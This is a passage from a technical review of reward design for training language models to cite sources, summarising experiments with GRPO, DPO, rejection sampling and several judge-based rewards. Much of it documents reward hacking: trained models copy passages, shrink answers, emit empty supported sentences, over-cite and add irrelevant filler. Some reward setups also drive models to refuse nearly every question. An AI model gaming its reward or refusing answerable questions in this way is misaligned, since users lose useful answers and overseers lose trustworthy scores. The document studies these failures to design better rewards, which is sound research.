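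An experiment with random errors found little difference between rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model to write code while flipping some of the pass-or-fail rewards. When training rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5% of the wrong ones, the model's best test score was 0.896. The score was 0.878 with the rates reversed, and 0.781 when both rates were 50% and the reward carried no information. Nearly all of these settings had a single run, and the differences don't establish that either error is worse in general.

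The direction of the judge's errors matters more when some claims are scored without the judge. Under the TREC rule, an uncited sentence earns 0, while a citation that the assessors would reject earns 0.39 from GPT-4o. A policy trained on those labels would earn more reward by attaching a citation to every sentence, even when none of its sources supports the claim. The gain might be smaller for a citation picked at random, because the TREC systems had mostly chosen passages on the right topic. But such passages are easy to find, and GPT-4o tends to label them as partial support.

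Strict errors create the opposite incentive. LongCite and DeepRubric give full marks to an uncited sentence that needs no citation. If their judge rejected good citations as often as GPT-OSS-120B did, a well-supported claim would score only 0.53 on average, so the policy could raise its score by making fewer claims that need a source. Leung and colleagues also suggest that a strict judge may teach a model to hedge too much or cite too little, although they didn't train a model.

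A policy can also exploit errors that depend on how a claim is written. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. In one experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) accepted numerical answers within a range around the correct one, then halved the range so that it lay entirely on one side. The narrower range accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but led to worse results, apparently because all the remaining errors pushed the model in the same direction. The evidence is mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model, so it only suggests what could happen with citations.

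### Reliable rankings from unreliable labels

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of their study, suggests that language models could replace human judges, partly because GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems so similarly. The paper measures this similarity with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For weighted precision on the from-scratch topics, τ was 0.884 for systems but only 0.47 for individual answers. Ignoring ties, GPT-4o and the assessors put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order, but only 74% of pairs of answers.

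Ranking agreement can fall while label agreement rises. On the post-edited topics, where the labels matched 72% of the time instead of 56%, τ for the system ranking was lower, at 0.792. That part of the study had fewer topics, which makes the ranking less stable.

Systems are easier to rank than single answers because each system's score averages about 150 judgements, so many errors cancel, and uniform leniency doesn't affect the order. A single answer has far fewer claims. Suppose two answers of ten claims each differ in only one claim, which is fully supported in one answer and unsupported in the other. If GPT-4o makes errors independently at the rates in the TREC table, it scores the better answer higher only about 56% of the time, ties the two 13% of the time and scores the worse one higher 31% of the time. For two systems that differ by the same proportion over 150 claims each, it would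 rank the better one higher about 90% of the time.

GRPO depends on ranking answers within a group, which is harder than ranking the TREC systems. The answers come from one policy and may differ by only a claim or two, whereas the TREC systems' weighted precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.79. But training averages over many groups, so random errors mostly slow it down.

Errors that favour a particular kind of sentence don't average out in training, and a ranking of systems may not reveal them. If every system pairs unsupported claims with on-topic passages about equally often, a judge that overrates such claims raises all the scores together and the ranking barely changes. If some systems do this more than others, the distortion can be large. In the TREC 2025 data, the assessors gave two systems weighted recalls of 0.78 and 0.48, but GPT-OSS-120B gave them 0.82 and 0.79. Training can produce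 the same kind of difference between a policy and its starting point, because the reward favours whatever the judge overrates.

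## Training on the reward: selection, preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling and preference pairs use scores only to rank answers, while reinforcement learning also uses how far apart the scores are. The partial-credit value λ therefore matters less for selection than for reinforcement learning.

### When λ changes the ranking

Suppose the policy writes two answers to a question, each with two claims. The first has one fully supported claim and one unsupported claim, so it averages 0.5. The second has two partially supported claims, so it averages λ. The two tie when λ is 0.5, while a lower λ favours the first and a higher λ favours the second. This is the only ranking of two-claim answers that λ can reverse, so rejection sampling would select the same answers with λ at 0.1 as at 0.4.

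Longer answers have more of these turning points. If two answers have the same number of claims, and one has *a* more fully supported claims while the other has *b* more partially supported ones, their ranking flips at λ = *a*/*b*. With ten claims per answer, the lowest turning point is 1/10, so every λ between 0 and 0.1 gives the same ranking. In that range, the answer with more fully supported claims ranks higher, and partial support only breaks ties.

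Half credit produces many ties because two partially supported claims score the same as one fully supported and one unsupported claim. Ten claims can be divided among the three labels in 66 ways, but half credit gives only 21 different averages. Setting λ, the credit for partial support, to 0.45 gives 66 different averages. This breaks the ties in favour of the answer with more fully supported claims and leaves all other rankings unchanged.

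A program can also keep every answer that scores above a cut-off. λ can then change which answers enter the training data, even if it doesn't change their ranking. For example, an answer with seven fully supported claims and three partially supported ones averages 0.85 with half credit (λ = 0.5) but 0.76 with λ = 0.2, so it would pass a cut-off of 0.8 only with half credit.

In reinforcement learning, λ matters even when the ranking stays the same. In the earlier group of one fully supported, four partially supported and three unsupported answers, GRPO discourages partial support when λ is 0.2 and reinforces it when λ is 0.5. Rejection sampling would keep the fully supported answer in both cases.

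### One reward per answer or one per sentence

Huang and colleagues ran an early controlled study that used both selection and reinforcement learning. They started with Llama-2-7B, which cited sources for very few of its sentences even when the prompt contained examples, so they first fine-tuned it on cited answers from ChatGPT. They then trained it on about 3,000 questions, each with five retrieved passages. The questions came from the three datasets in ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers: ASQA (ambiguous questions), ELI5 (questions that need explanations) and QAMPARI (questions answered with lists).

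The reward had three parts, each placed at a particular point in the text:

- *Correctness*: +0.2 for each expected point that the answer includes and −0.2 for each one it misses, with the total placed on the answer's last token.
- *Citation recall*: +0.2 if the cited passages together entail the sentence and −0.2 otherwise, placed on the sentence's last token.
- *Citation precision*: +0.2 for each useful citation and −0.2 for any other, placed on its closing bracket.

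A citation counts as useful only if the cited passages together entail the whole sentence, and its own passage either entails the sentence alone or adds support the others lack. A partially supported sentence therefore fails, and so do its citations. A sentence with one citation earns 0.4 if the passage fully supports it and −0.4 otherwise, so partial support scores the same as an irrelevant citation. An uncited sentence loses only 0.2, so deleting the citation from a partially supported sentence would raise its reward.

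Under this rule, an answer about Purdue University's American football players counts as a complete failure. According to one passage, 34 former players had received all-star recognition, and according to another, four were in the Pro Football Hall of Fame. The trained model wrote that four of "these players" were in the Hall of Fame, although neither passage established that the four were among the 34. A judge with three labels could have called this partial support.

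Plain rejection sampling picked the best of 16 complete answers. The sentence-by-sentence version wrote two possible next sentences for each of eight unfinished answers and kept the best eight of the 16 results. It repeated this until the answers were finished or reached a length limit. In both versions, the best answer became a fine-tuning example.

Reinforcement learning used PPO, with the rewards either placed at the points listed above or summed on the last token. This compares several local rewards with one reward per answer. It doesn't test graded labels, because both versions use the same yes-or-no judgements.

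| Training | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT only | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| PPO, one reward | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| PPO, local rewards | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, whole answers | 38.0 | 74.9 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 49.0 |
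| Rejection sampling, by sentence | 40.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Both methods, one reward | 37.3 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| Both methods, local rewards | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| ChatGPT with examples in its prompt | 40.0 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 47.6 |

Local rewards did better in nearly every comparison, and rejection sampling followed by PPO gave the best citations. The gains were much smaller on QAMPARI, where citation recall rose from 18.7 to 19.5. Correctness on ELI5 fell from 12.0 to 11.5.

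Rejection sampling alone also beat PPO alone, but this comparison isn't fair. Rejection sampling selected answers using TRUE, the same entailment model that computes ALCE's citation scores. For PPO, Huang and colleagues used a smaller entailment model to save time.

The size of the rewards also matters because PPO subtracts the KL penalty from them. With β at 0.3, as in the Llama experiments, doubling the probability of one token adds about 0.21 to the penalty, slightly more than the citation-recall reward for a supported sentence. Rewards of ±1 would represent the same judgements but let the policy move much further from its starting point.

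Huang and colleagues also tested removing both citation rewards. In models trained on one dataset at a time with sentence-by-sentence rejection sampling, this lowered citation recall from 77.7 to 49.5 on ASQA and from 61.3 to 41.1 on ELI5. Recall on both datasets was then lower than before rejection sampling, so selecting for correctness alone made the citations worse.

The improvement carried over to ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that the model hadn't trained on. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% to 66.1%. The answers had fewer sentences, but the number of supported ones still rose from about 3,740 to 4,140. The answers' measured factual accuracy barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%, as one would expect if the reward improves support but not truth.

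Llama 2 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT are long out of date, so beating that ChatGPT is now only of historical interest. Most of the later studies start from Llama 3.1 or Qwen3. The comparisons between training methods are still informative, although a stronger starting model may gain less.

### Preference pairs without support labels

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replaced the judge's labels with a continuous score computed from the model's own probabilities. For each statement, a program removes the cited sentences from the source document and calculates how likely the model would be to write the same statement. It then repeats the calculation with only the cited sentences left in. The score is

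log *p*(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log *p*(statement, given everything else).

If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.02, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. A good citation should be enough to produce the statement, and removing it should make the statement unlikely.

This score is graded, but it doesn't measure what fraction of a claim has support. Citing source A for sentence 2 of the bridge answer would raise the sentence's probability by an amount that depends on how hard the bridge's length is to guess without the source. If the model could already predict the length, even a perfect citation would raise the probability very little. The score is closer to a test of whether the model derived the sentence from the source than of whether the source supports it. It would also undervalue a citation if another passage contained the same fact.

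Chuang and colleagues applied the score to the eight-billion-parameter LongCite model. For each statement, they sampled ten sets of citations and kept the highest-scoring set, leaving the statement unchanged. On LongCite's benchmark, this raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 without any training. They then built preference pairs from 2,000 questions, with the reselected citations in the preferred answer and the original citations in the other. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. Training alone raised F1 to 77.9, and also selecting among ten sets of citations at answer time raised it to 79.1. Answer correctness hardly changed.

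One published example shows how much the training method can matter even when the scores are the same. Four sets of citations for a statement scored 0.578, 0.547, 0.461 and 0.375. The best set contained the three sentences the statement needed. The second-best, which the model had originally written, missed one of them and included an irrelevant one. In a preference pair with the best set, the second-best is the rejected answer, however small the gap. GRPO would have given it an advantage of +0.72 because it scored well above the group's average.

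Chuang and colleagues also compared preference pairs with ordinary fine-tuning on the selected citations, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents.

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuning on selected citations | 68.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |
| Preference pairs | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 |

Fine-tuning and preference pairs both improved recall, but only preference pairs improved precision. This is probably because fine-tuning shows the model which sentences to cite, while a preference pair also shows it which ones to leave out.

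A model trained on preference pairs also learns any incidental difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on these pairs learned to cite more text. Its F1 fell to 60.5, below its score before training. Chuang and colleagues prevented this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until the lengths matched. More data didn't necessarily help, since training on 8,000 examples gave an F1 of only 64.4. The researchers suspect that the model drifted too far because SimPO has no frozen copy of the original model to limit the drift.

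The rejected answers also have to contain realistic mistakes. When Chuang and colleagues created rejected answers by randomly shifting correct citations, F1 fell to about 42.

### Turning a continuous score into pass or fail

A reward can also start from a continuous score and discard most of its detail. In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an answer, list the errors in its citations and then write a corrected version. A small model called AlignScore rates from 0 to 1 how well each cited passage supports its sentence, and a threshold turns this rating into a match or a mismatch. Another model checks whether the citation is relevant to the question.

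Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of this process, keeping a correction only if it improved on the first attempt in both citations and correctness. In reinforcement learning, a corrected answer earned +1 if its citation F1 was at least 0.8 and its correctness at least 0.45, and −1 otherwise. The thresholds for the first attempt were slightly lower. Further rewards depended on how accurately the model identified its own errors and whether the correction was at least as good as the first attempt.

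If correctness is adequate, citation scores of 0.2 and 0.79 both receive −1, and scores of 0.81 and 1 both receive +1. Raising the score from 0.2 to 0.79 therefore doesn't change this part of the reward, while raising it from 0.79 to 0.81 changes it from −1 to +1. This gives the policy little guidance unless it already produces some answers near the threshold, which the fine-tuning stage makes more likely.

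With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, FineRef reached a citation F1 of 84.9 on ASQA and 76.3 on ELI5. CaLF, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a model on a filtered selection of its own answers, reached 81.5 and 73.1. However, FineRef's first attempts scored only 77.4 on ASQA before correction, so its lead over CaLF depends on writing the answer twice and is not due to the reward alone.

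Removing reinforcement learning lowered FineRef's citation F1 on ASQA from 85.2 to 80.6. This ablation removes every reward at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the support score or of converting that score to pass or fail.

### Adding a reward for refusing

A citation reward gives no useful guidance when none of the passages contains an answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, addressed this with a two-stage training method they call Ground-GRPO. The first stage used 300 answerable questions, and the second used 3,000, half of them unanswerable from the passages supplied.

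A statement containing a correct answer earned 0.5. It gained another 0.5 if an entailment model found that the citation supported it, and lost 0.5 if not. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore scored 0, the same as a wrong statement. The reward had no middle score for partial support. In the second stage, the policy also earned 0.5 for attempting an answerable question, and up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable one in words close to a standard refusal.

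The refusal stage corrected a side effect of the first stage. Before training, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode answered 83% of ExpertQA questions. After the first stage alone, it answered 99%, and its score for refusing appropriately fell from 43.7 to 25.9. After both stages, it answered 53% and its refusal score was 60.9. Its citation score rose from 42.7 before training to 57.1 after both stages, higher than after either stage alone.

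Across three models and the three ALCE datasets, training raised Trust-Score (the average of the correctness, refusal and citation scores) by 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 for ordinary instruction-tuned ones. But the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model went from refusing almost every question to refusing none, and one Qwen model got worse on ASQA. Sim and colleagues compared the stages with each other, but this doesn't show how much the citation reward contributed.

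### Evidence rewards for correct and incorrect answers

*Chaining the Evidence* uses citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) to train search agents on questions that require several linked facts. A language model first breaks each question into single facts. An agent gets credit for a fact if its final answer names everyone and everything the fact involves, its cited pages fully support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. Each judgement is yes or no, but the reward is graded because it depends on the share of facts that pass. The program divides this share by the highest share in the group of attempts, so an attempt that supports only two of ten facts still gets the full evidence score if no other attempt supports more.

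The experiments used 2,234 artificial questions and Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The baseline was GRPO that rewarded only a correct final answer. With the longer of two context limits, adding the evidence reward raised average accuracy on four search benchmarks by 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger one.

The evidence also improved. In a set of questions that every version of the larger model answered correctly, each question had about ten facts to support. The model supported 6.2 of them before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training with a reward for correct answers alone, and 6.6 after training with the evidence reward. Apparently, an agent rewarded only for correct answers learns to skip some of the checking.

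One ablation shows that the size of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers matters in reinforcement learning. When wrong answers could also earn the evidence reward, instead of earning nothing, the smaller model's average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 27.1%, below the 28.7% it reached with no evidence reward.

With a weight of 0.3 on evidence, a wrong answer could earn at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so correct answers still ranked higher. But suppose one of eight attempts is correct and earns 1, another is wrong but well cited and earns 0.3, and the other six earn 0. The mean is about 0.16, so GRPO assigns the well-cited wrong answer an advantage of +0.41 and reinforces it. Rejection sampling would have kept only the correct answer.

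Comparing evidence weights of 0 and 0.3 measures the effect of the whole evidence reward, not of the support check alone, because that reward also requires the agent to name the right things and connect the facts. Removing only the connection requirement lowered the smaller model's average to 31.9%, because the agent learned to find things that matched single facts but had nothing to do with the answer.

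### Three support labels in a training reward

DR Tulu is the only one of these systems whose training reward uses full, partial and no support. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues give its citation reward as

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim F1 + 0.4 × share of valid source IDs.

The bridge answer has an average claim F1 of 0.417 and cites only real sources, so it earns 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65.

Shao and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples, most of them from GPT-5. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, with eight reports per question and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. On ScholarQA-CS2, citation precision rose from 65.3 to 90.5 during reinforcement learning, and citation recall rose by 20 points. The benchmark's overall score, which is the average of these two measures and two content measures, rose from 72.3 to 88.3. Citations account for 11.3 of those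 16 points.

This calculation also helps to interpret the test that switched off the citation reward after step 650. The versions with and without the reward differed by only 0.3 points on ScholarQA-CS2. If switching it off had lowered citation precision and recall by five points each, the overall score would have dropped by 2.5 points unless the content scores had risen to compensate. The citation reward probably had little effect by that stage.

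Shao and colleagues also tried selection before reinforcement learning. They generated reports with the fine-tuned model, kept those that scored above 0.6 on both the rubric and citation precision, and fine-tuned the model again on them. This slightly improved the model, but after reinforcement learning it did worse on ScholarQA-CS2 and a health benchmark than a model that had skipped the step. In the study by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, selection before PPO gave the best citations. Selection may have hurt in the first study because fine-tuning a model on its own best answers makes later answers more alike, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer differences to learn from, but neither study tested this.

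### The missing comparison

The table shows how each system scored support, and which ablation came closest to isolating the effect of that score.

| Study | Support signal in training | What the closest ablation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes or no | Removed both citation rewards |
| Chuang and colleagues | Continuous, without labels | Used only one half of the score |
| Peng and colleagues | Continuous, then pass or fail | Removed all reinforcement learning |
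| Sim and colleagues | Yes or no | Removed one of the two training stages |
| *Chaining the Evidence* | Yes or no for each fact | Removed the whole evidence reward |
| Shao and colleagues | Full, partial or none | Removed the citation reward after step 650 |

None of these ablations compares graded support labels with yes-or-no labels while keeping the rest of the training the same. Comparing results across the studies can't isolate the effect of graded labels either, because the studies also differ in their starting models, judges, data and other rewards.

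The experiment would be easy to run with the DR Tulu reward, since changing the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0 would make its recall labels binary. The two versions would need to use different rewards from the first step of reinforcement learning, so that the policy trained on binary labels never learns from half credit. Each version would also need several runs, and a separate judge to count fully and partially supported claims. An average that gives half credit could rise even if the policy had replaced unsupported claims with partially supported ones and never learned to support a claim fully.

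## Raising the score by copying, shortening and over-citing

If support is the only thing rewarded, a policy could raise its support score without writing better answers, even if the judge never made a mistake. It could copy sentences from its sources, leave out anything difficult, or cite every page it has found.

### Copying from the passages

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from a few supplied passages. The answers contain no citation marks, so the judge checks each sentence against all the passages at once. It estimates the probability that the passages support the sentence, and a probability of at least 0.5 counts as support. The reward is the share of supported sentences, which is close to citation recall with no label for partial support.

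Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that appear verbatim in the passages, and as authored otherwise. In Qwen3.5-9B's answers to ASQA questions before training, the judge found 15.3% of authored sentences unsupported, compared with 4.2% of copied ones. Human labels on a different set of answers show a similar gap, with errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones.

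If *s*ₐ and *s*꜀ are the shares of authored and copied sentences that have support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, then

reward = *s*ₐ + ρ(*s*꜀ − *s*ₐ).

At Qwen's rates, an answer with no copied sentences would score 0.85 on average, and one made up entirely of copied sentences would score 0.96. The model can raise its reward by copying more, without getting better at writing its own supported sentences. Rejection sampling also favors copying, since picking the best-scoring of eight answers raised the amount of copied text for every model and dataset tested.

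The next table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. An "empty" sentence is one that the judge accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of the supported authored sentences. Exact match is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

| Training | Support score | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
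|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO produced an almost perfect support score but much worse answers. By the end of training, 81% of the answers contained no sentences the model had written itself. The answers also became very short, because the score is an average over sentences. Deleting any sentence that scores below the average raises it, and a single copied sentence is enough for a perfect score.

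Llama-3.1-8B reached the same result with very little copying. After training, its most frequent sentences were "A film was made" and "A song was released". Its support score was 99.8 and its exact match was 0.5.

DPO also increased copying. Pham and colleagues tried to prevent this by building preference pairs in which both answers copied about equally, but copied text still rose to 44.9%.

### Penalties that moved the problem elsewhere

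The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more than twice as often. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With this experiment's β of 0.04, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 12-fold, even if it scores higher only because it is copied or empty. A larger β would reduce both the shortcuts and the real improvements.

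The copy penalty subtracted 0.071 times the share of copied text from the reward. That weight was chosen to match the difference in support between copied and authored sentences on the training questions, so copying should no longer have earned a higher reward. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. The judge apparently accepted statements such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" on the basis of the question alone. Across all the models and datasets tested, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part. A better judge would have rejected those refusals, but it would still have accepted statements as uninformative as "A film was made".

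### Giving credit only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a reward called authored-sentence credit (ASC), which changes GRPO in two ways. First, a sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- less than half of it is copied from the passages
- the judge does not accept it from the question alone
- the judge finds that the passages support it

The credit for a sentence that passes depends on the judge's probability *p*:

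credit = 1 − ln *p* / ln 0.5.

This gives 0 when *p* is 0.5, 0.26 when it is 0.6, 0.85 when it is 0.9 and 1 when the judge is certain. The credit depends on the judge's confidence, not on how much of the sentence is supported, so a half-supported sentence should earn nothing.

Second, ASC compares sentences with each other by applying GRPO's formula to the credits of all the sentences in all the answers to a question. Each sentence therefore gets its own advantage instead of sharing one with the whole answer.

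Suppose two answers each have two supported authored sentences. The first also has one copied sentence, and the second has one unsupported sentence. Their ordinary support scores are 1 and 0.67. If the judge is certain about the supported sentences, the advantages are as follows.

| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: two authored, supported | +1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 1: one copied | +1 | −1.41 |
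| Answer 2: two authored, supported | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 2: one unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two good sentences in the second answer. Copied sentences are often reinforced in practice, too. Pham and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages for answers from untrained models and found that, excluding advantages of zero, 72% of copied sentences had a positive advantage, compared with 76% of supported authored sentences that were not empty. Under ASC, a sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in its group.

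Four models of three to nine billion parameters were trained, and each was tested on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. According to a separate judge, Gemma-4-31B, ASC reduced the share of authored sentences without support by a median of 38%. According to another checker, the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. The next table gives the averages for Qwen3.5-9B. All the trained versions used the same KL penalty.

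| Reward | Authored sentences without support | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Support score | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Support score with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Yes-or-no support for each sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

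The fourth row shows that rewarding sentences separately doesn't by itself prevent copying. Huang and colleagues' sentence-level rewards have no copy test either, so they could also encourage copying.

Removing parts of ASC brought back the problems those parts were meant to prevent. Without the copy test, copied text rose to 33.3%. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. Going back to one advantage per answer raised the error rate on four of the five datasets.

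Replacing the graded credit with a yes-or-no reward raised the error rate on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Nothing else changed between the two versions, so this is a cleaner comparison than most. The result supports grading by confidence, at least for this judge and model, but it doesn't test half credit for partial support.

People also checked authored sentences from answers to 250 ELI5 questions. They found 33.2% of the untrained Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction is 38% when calculated from Gemma's labels for the same model and dataset. The improvement seems real but may be smaller than the automatic figures indicate.

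Two language models compared whole answers and rated ASC's about as good as the untrained models'. They did not rate any other trained version above the untrained models. ASC's average support score was 90.6, while training directly on that score gave 92.7, so choosing the version with the highest support score would have given worse answers.

ASC's copy test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Even so, models trained with ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. ASC would also need changing before it could train a model to write cited answers, because it checks each sentence against all the passages and wouldn't detect a citation to the wrong one.

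### When the reader wants the original wording

The models in these experiments were instructed to answer in their own words, so copying also violated the prompt. In other settings copying can be appropriate, since a reader who asks about a drug dose or a contract clause may need the exact wording. A paraphrase can turn a cautious recommendation into a firm one, as it often did in the clinical test described earlier. Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary support reward already suits applications that call for quotation.

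A system can also keep quotations separate from the answer, as GopherCite did. A program could then require each quotation to match the source exactly and apply the copy test only to the answer. This would keep the evidence easy to check without rewarding the model for answering with copied extracts.

### Rewarding refusals without encouraging too many

ASC gives no credit for refusing, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages contained no answer. On questions that the untrained model had rightly refused, Gemma usually rated the refusal above the ASC-trained model's response, which won only 32% of the comparisons. A separate reward for refusing could correct this, but it is easy to set too high.

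*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several facts, or to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. When reinforcement learning started without any example searches and refusing earned a fixed 0.05, the agent ended up refusing 99.9% of questions.

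The earlier condition for partial support may explain why such a small reward was enough. In a group with no correct answers, GRPO reinforces refusing just as strongly with a reward of 0.05 as with 0.5.

Their solution is to vary the reward with the difficulty of the question. They first estimate *p*, the agent's chance of answering correctly, and then set

reward for refusing = 1 − *p*^γ,

where a lower γ encourages the agent to keep trying. For a question it answers correctly a quarter of the time, refusing earns 0.75 when γ is 1 but only 0.24 when γ is 0.2. The reward also falls when the agent refuses more often than expected. With γ at 0.2, and after fine-tuning on example searches, the agent refused 19% of questions. It was right on 66.2% of those it answered, up from 55.9%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

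### Citing and searching too much

If a claim passes whenever at least one of its citations supports it, adding citations can never lower the score. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted 14% of bad citations in the benchmark described earlier. If a judge made errors at that rate independently, a claim with five bad citations would pass 53% of the time. Even with a perfect judge, the policy could cite ten pages to ensure it included the right one, and the reader would have to look through all ten.

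Zhang and colleagues discourage this with a penalty for redundant citations. For each question, their judge has a list of the facts needed to answer it. The judge counts how many of these facts the cited passages cover, then estimates how many of the citations are irrelevant or repeat one another. The penalty is 0 if there are none, 0.25 if they make up less than a quarter of the citations, 0.5 for a quarter to a half, and 1 for more than half. The agent's advantage is

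2 × correctness − redundancy + 3 × coverage,

after each term has been standardized separately within a group of 16 attempts. Correctness here includes the reward for refusing.

Standardizing the terms separately can cancel out the size of a penalty. If 15 attempts have no redundant citations and one has a few, that attempt loses 3.87 points, and it would lose the same amount if most of its citations were redundant.

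The weights can also reward over-citing. Suppose all the attempts are correct, but half cite everything and cover all the necessary facts, while the other half cite carefully and cover 80% of those facts. The first half gain 3 for coverage and lose 1 for redundancy, giving them an advantage of +2, and the careful half get −2. The redundancy penalty works when extra citations add no coverage, but here it is too weak to offset the coverage gain. The main experiments varied the reward for refusing, so they don't show how much the redundancy penalty helped.

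*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) penalizes searches instead. Its agent, also based on Qwen2.5-7B, searches medical sources and writes a summary of the evidence with a citation for each claim, followed by an answer. An entailment model scores each claim against each of its citations, and the claim gets the highest of those scores. Chen and colleagues were concerned that the agent would keep searching and cite many results to raise the chance that one would support the claim.

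Each search lowers the reward by 0.0125, up to a maximum of eight searches. The support term is half the average claim score, so if everything else stays the same, another search increases the reward only if it raises that average by more than 0.025. Removing this penalty had little effect. The share of claims with no citation or no support from their citations rose from 4.7% to 5.8%, and a measure of how well the summary covered the important evidence fell from 82.6 to 81.5.

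Penalizing searches also misses part of the problem, because it doesn't discourage an agent from citing every result of the searches it has already made. Scoring each citation, as LongCite's precision metric does, addresses over-citing more directly. DeepRubric, by contrast, rewards additional searches, so designers disagree about whether an agent needs to be pushed to search more or less.

### Supported filler

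A supported sentence in the model's own words can pass ASC's three tests without helping to answer the question. The number of supported authored sentences rose by 46% at the median, but the models' coverage of key points from the reference answers rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Some of the new sentences replaced copied ones, and others may have added useful content that the references lacked, but relevant content probably increased by much less than 46%.

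Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured filler in a related setting. They reproduced five methods for training models to write factual answers from memory, without citations. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. One of the methods, FactGRPO, uses a reward whose main term is

supported claims / (1 + all claims).

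An answer with five supported claims out of ten scores 0.45. Adding five supported claims on an unrelated topic raises the score to 0.63. The full reward includes a relevance term, but in the reproduction that term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3, and removing it made no measurable difference.

Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies that the FactGRPO model wrote. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. Their calculations show that such claims raise the reward, but their results don't show that training made them more common. The share was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote long answers, with FactGRPO at the bottom of the range. When they stopped counting irrelevant claims as successes, the share of successful claims in the biographies fell from 35.1% to 28.3% for the untrained model and from 34.2% to 30.1% for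 FactGRPO. On more varied instructions, however, the share fell slightly more for FactGRPO than for the untrained model. The reproduction used about a tenth of the original training steps, so the model may not have had time to learn to exploit the reward.

These losses are also upper limits, because the language model that judged relevance often removed relevant claims. Two people checked a sample and found that the model was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

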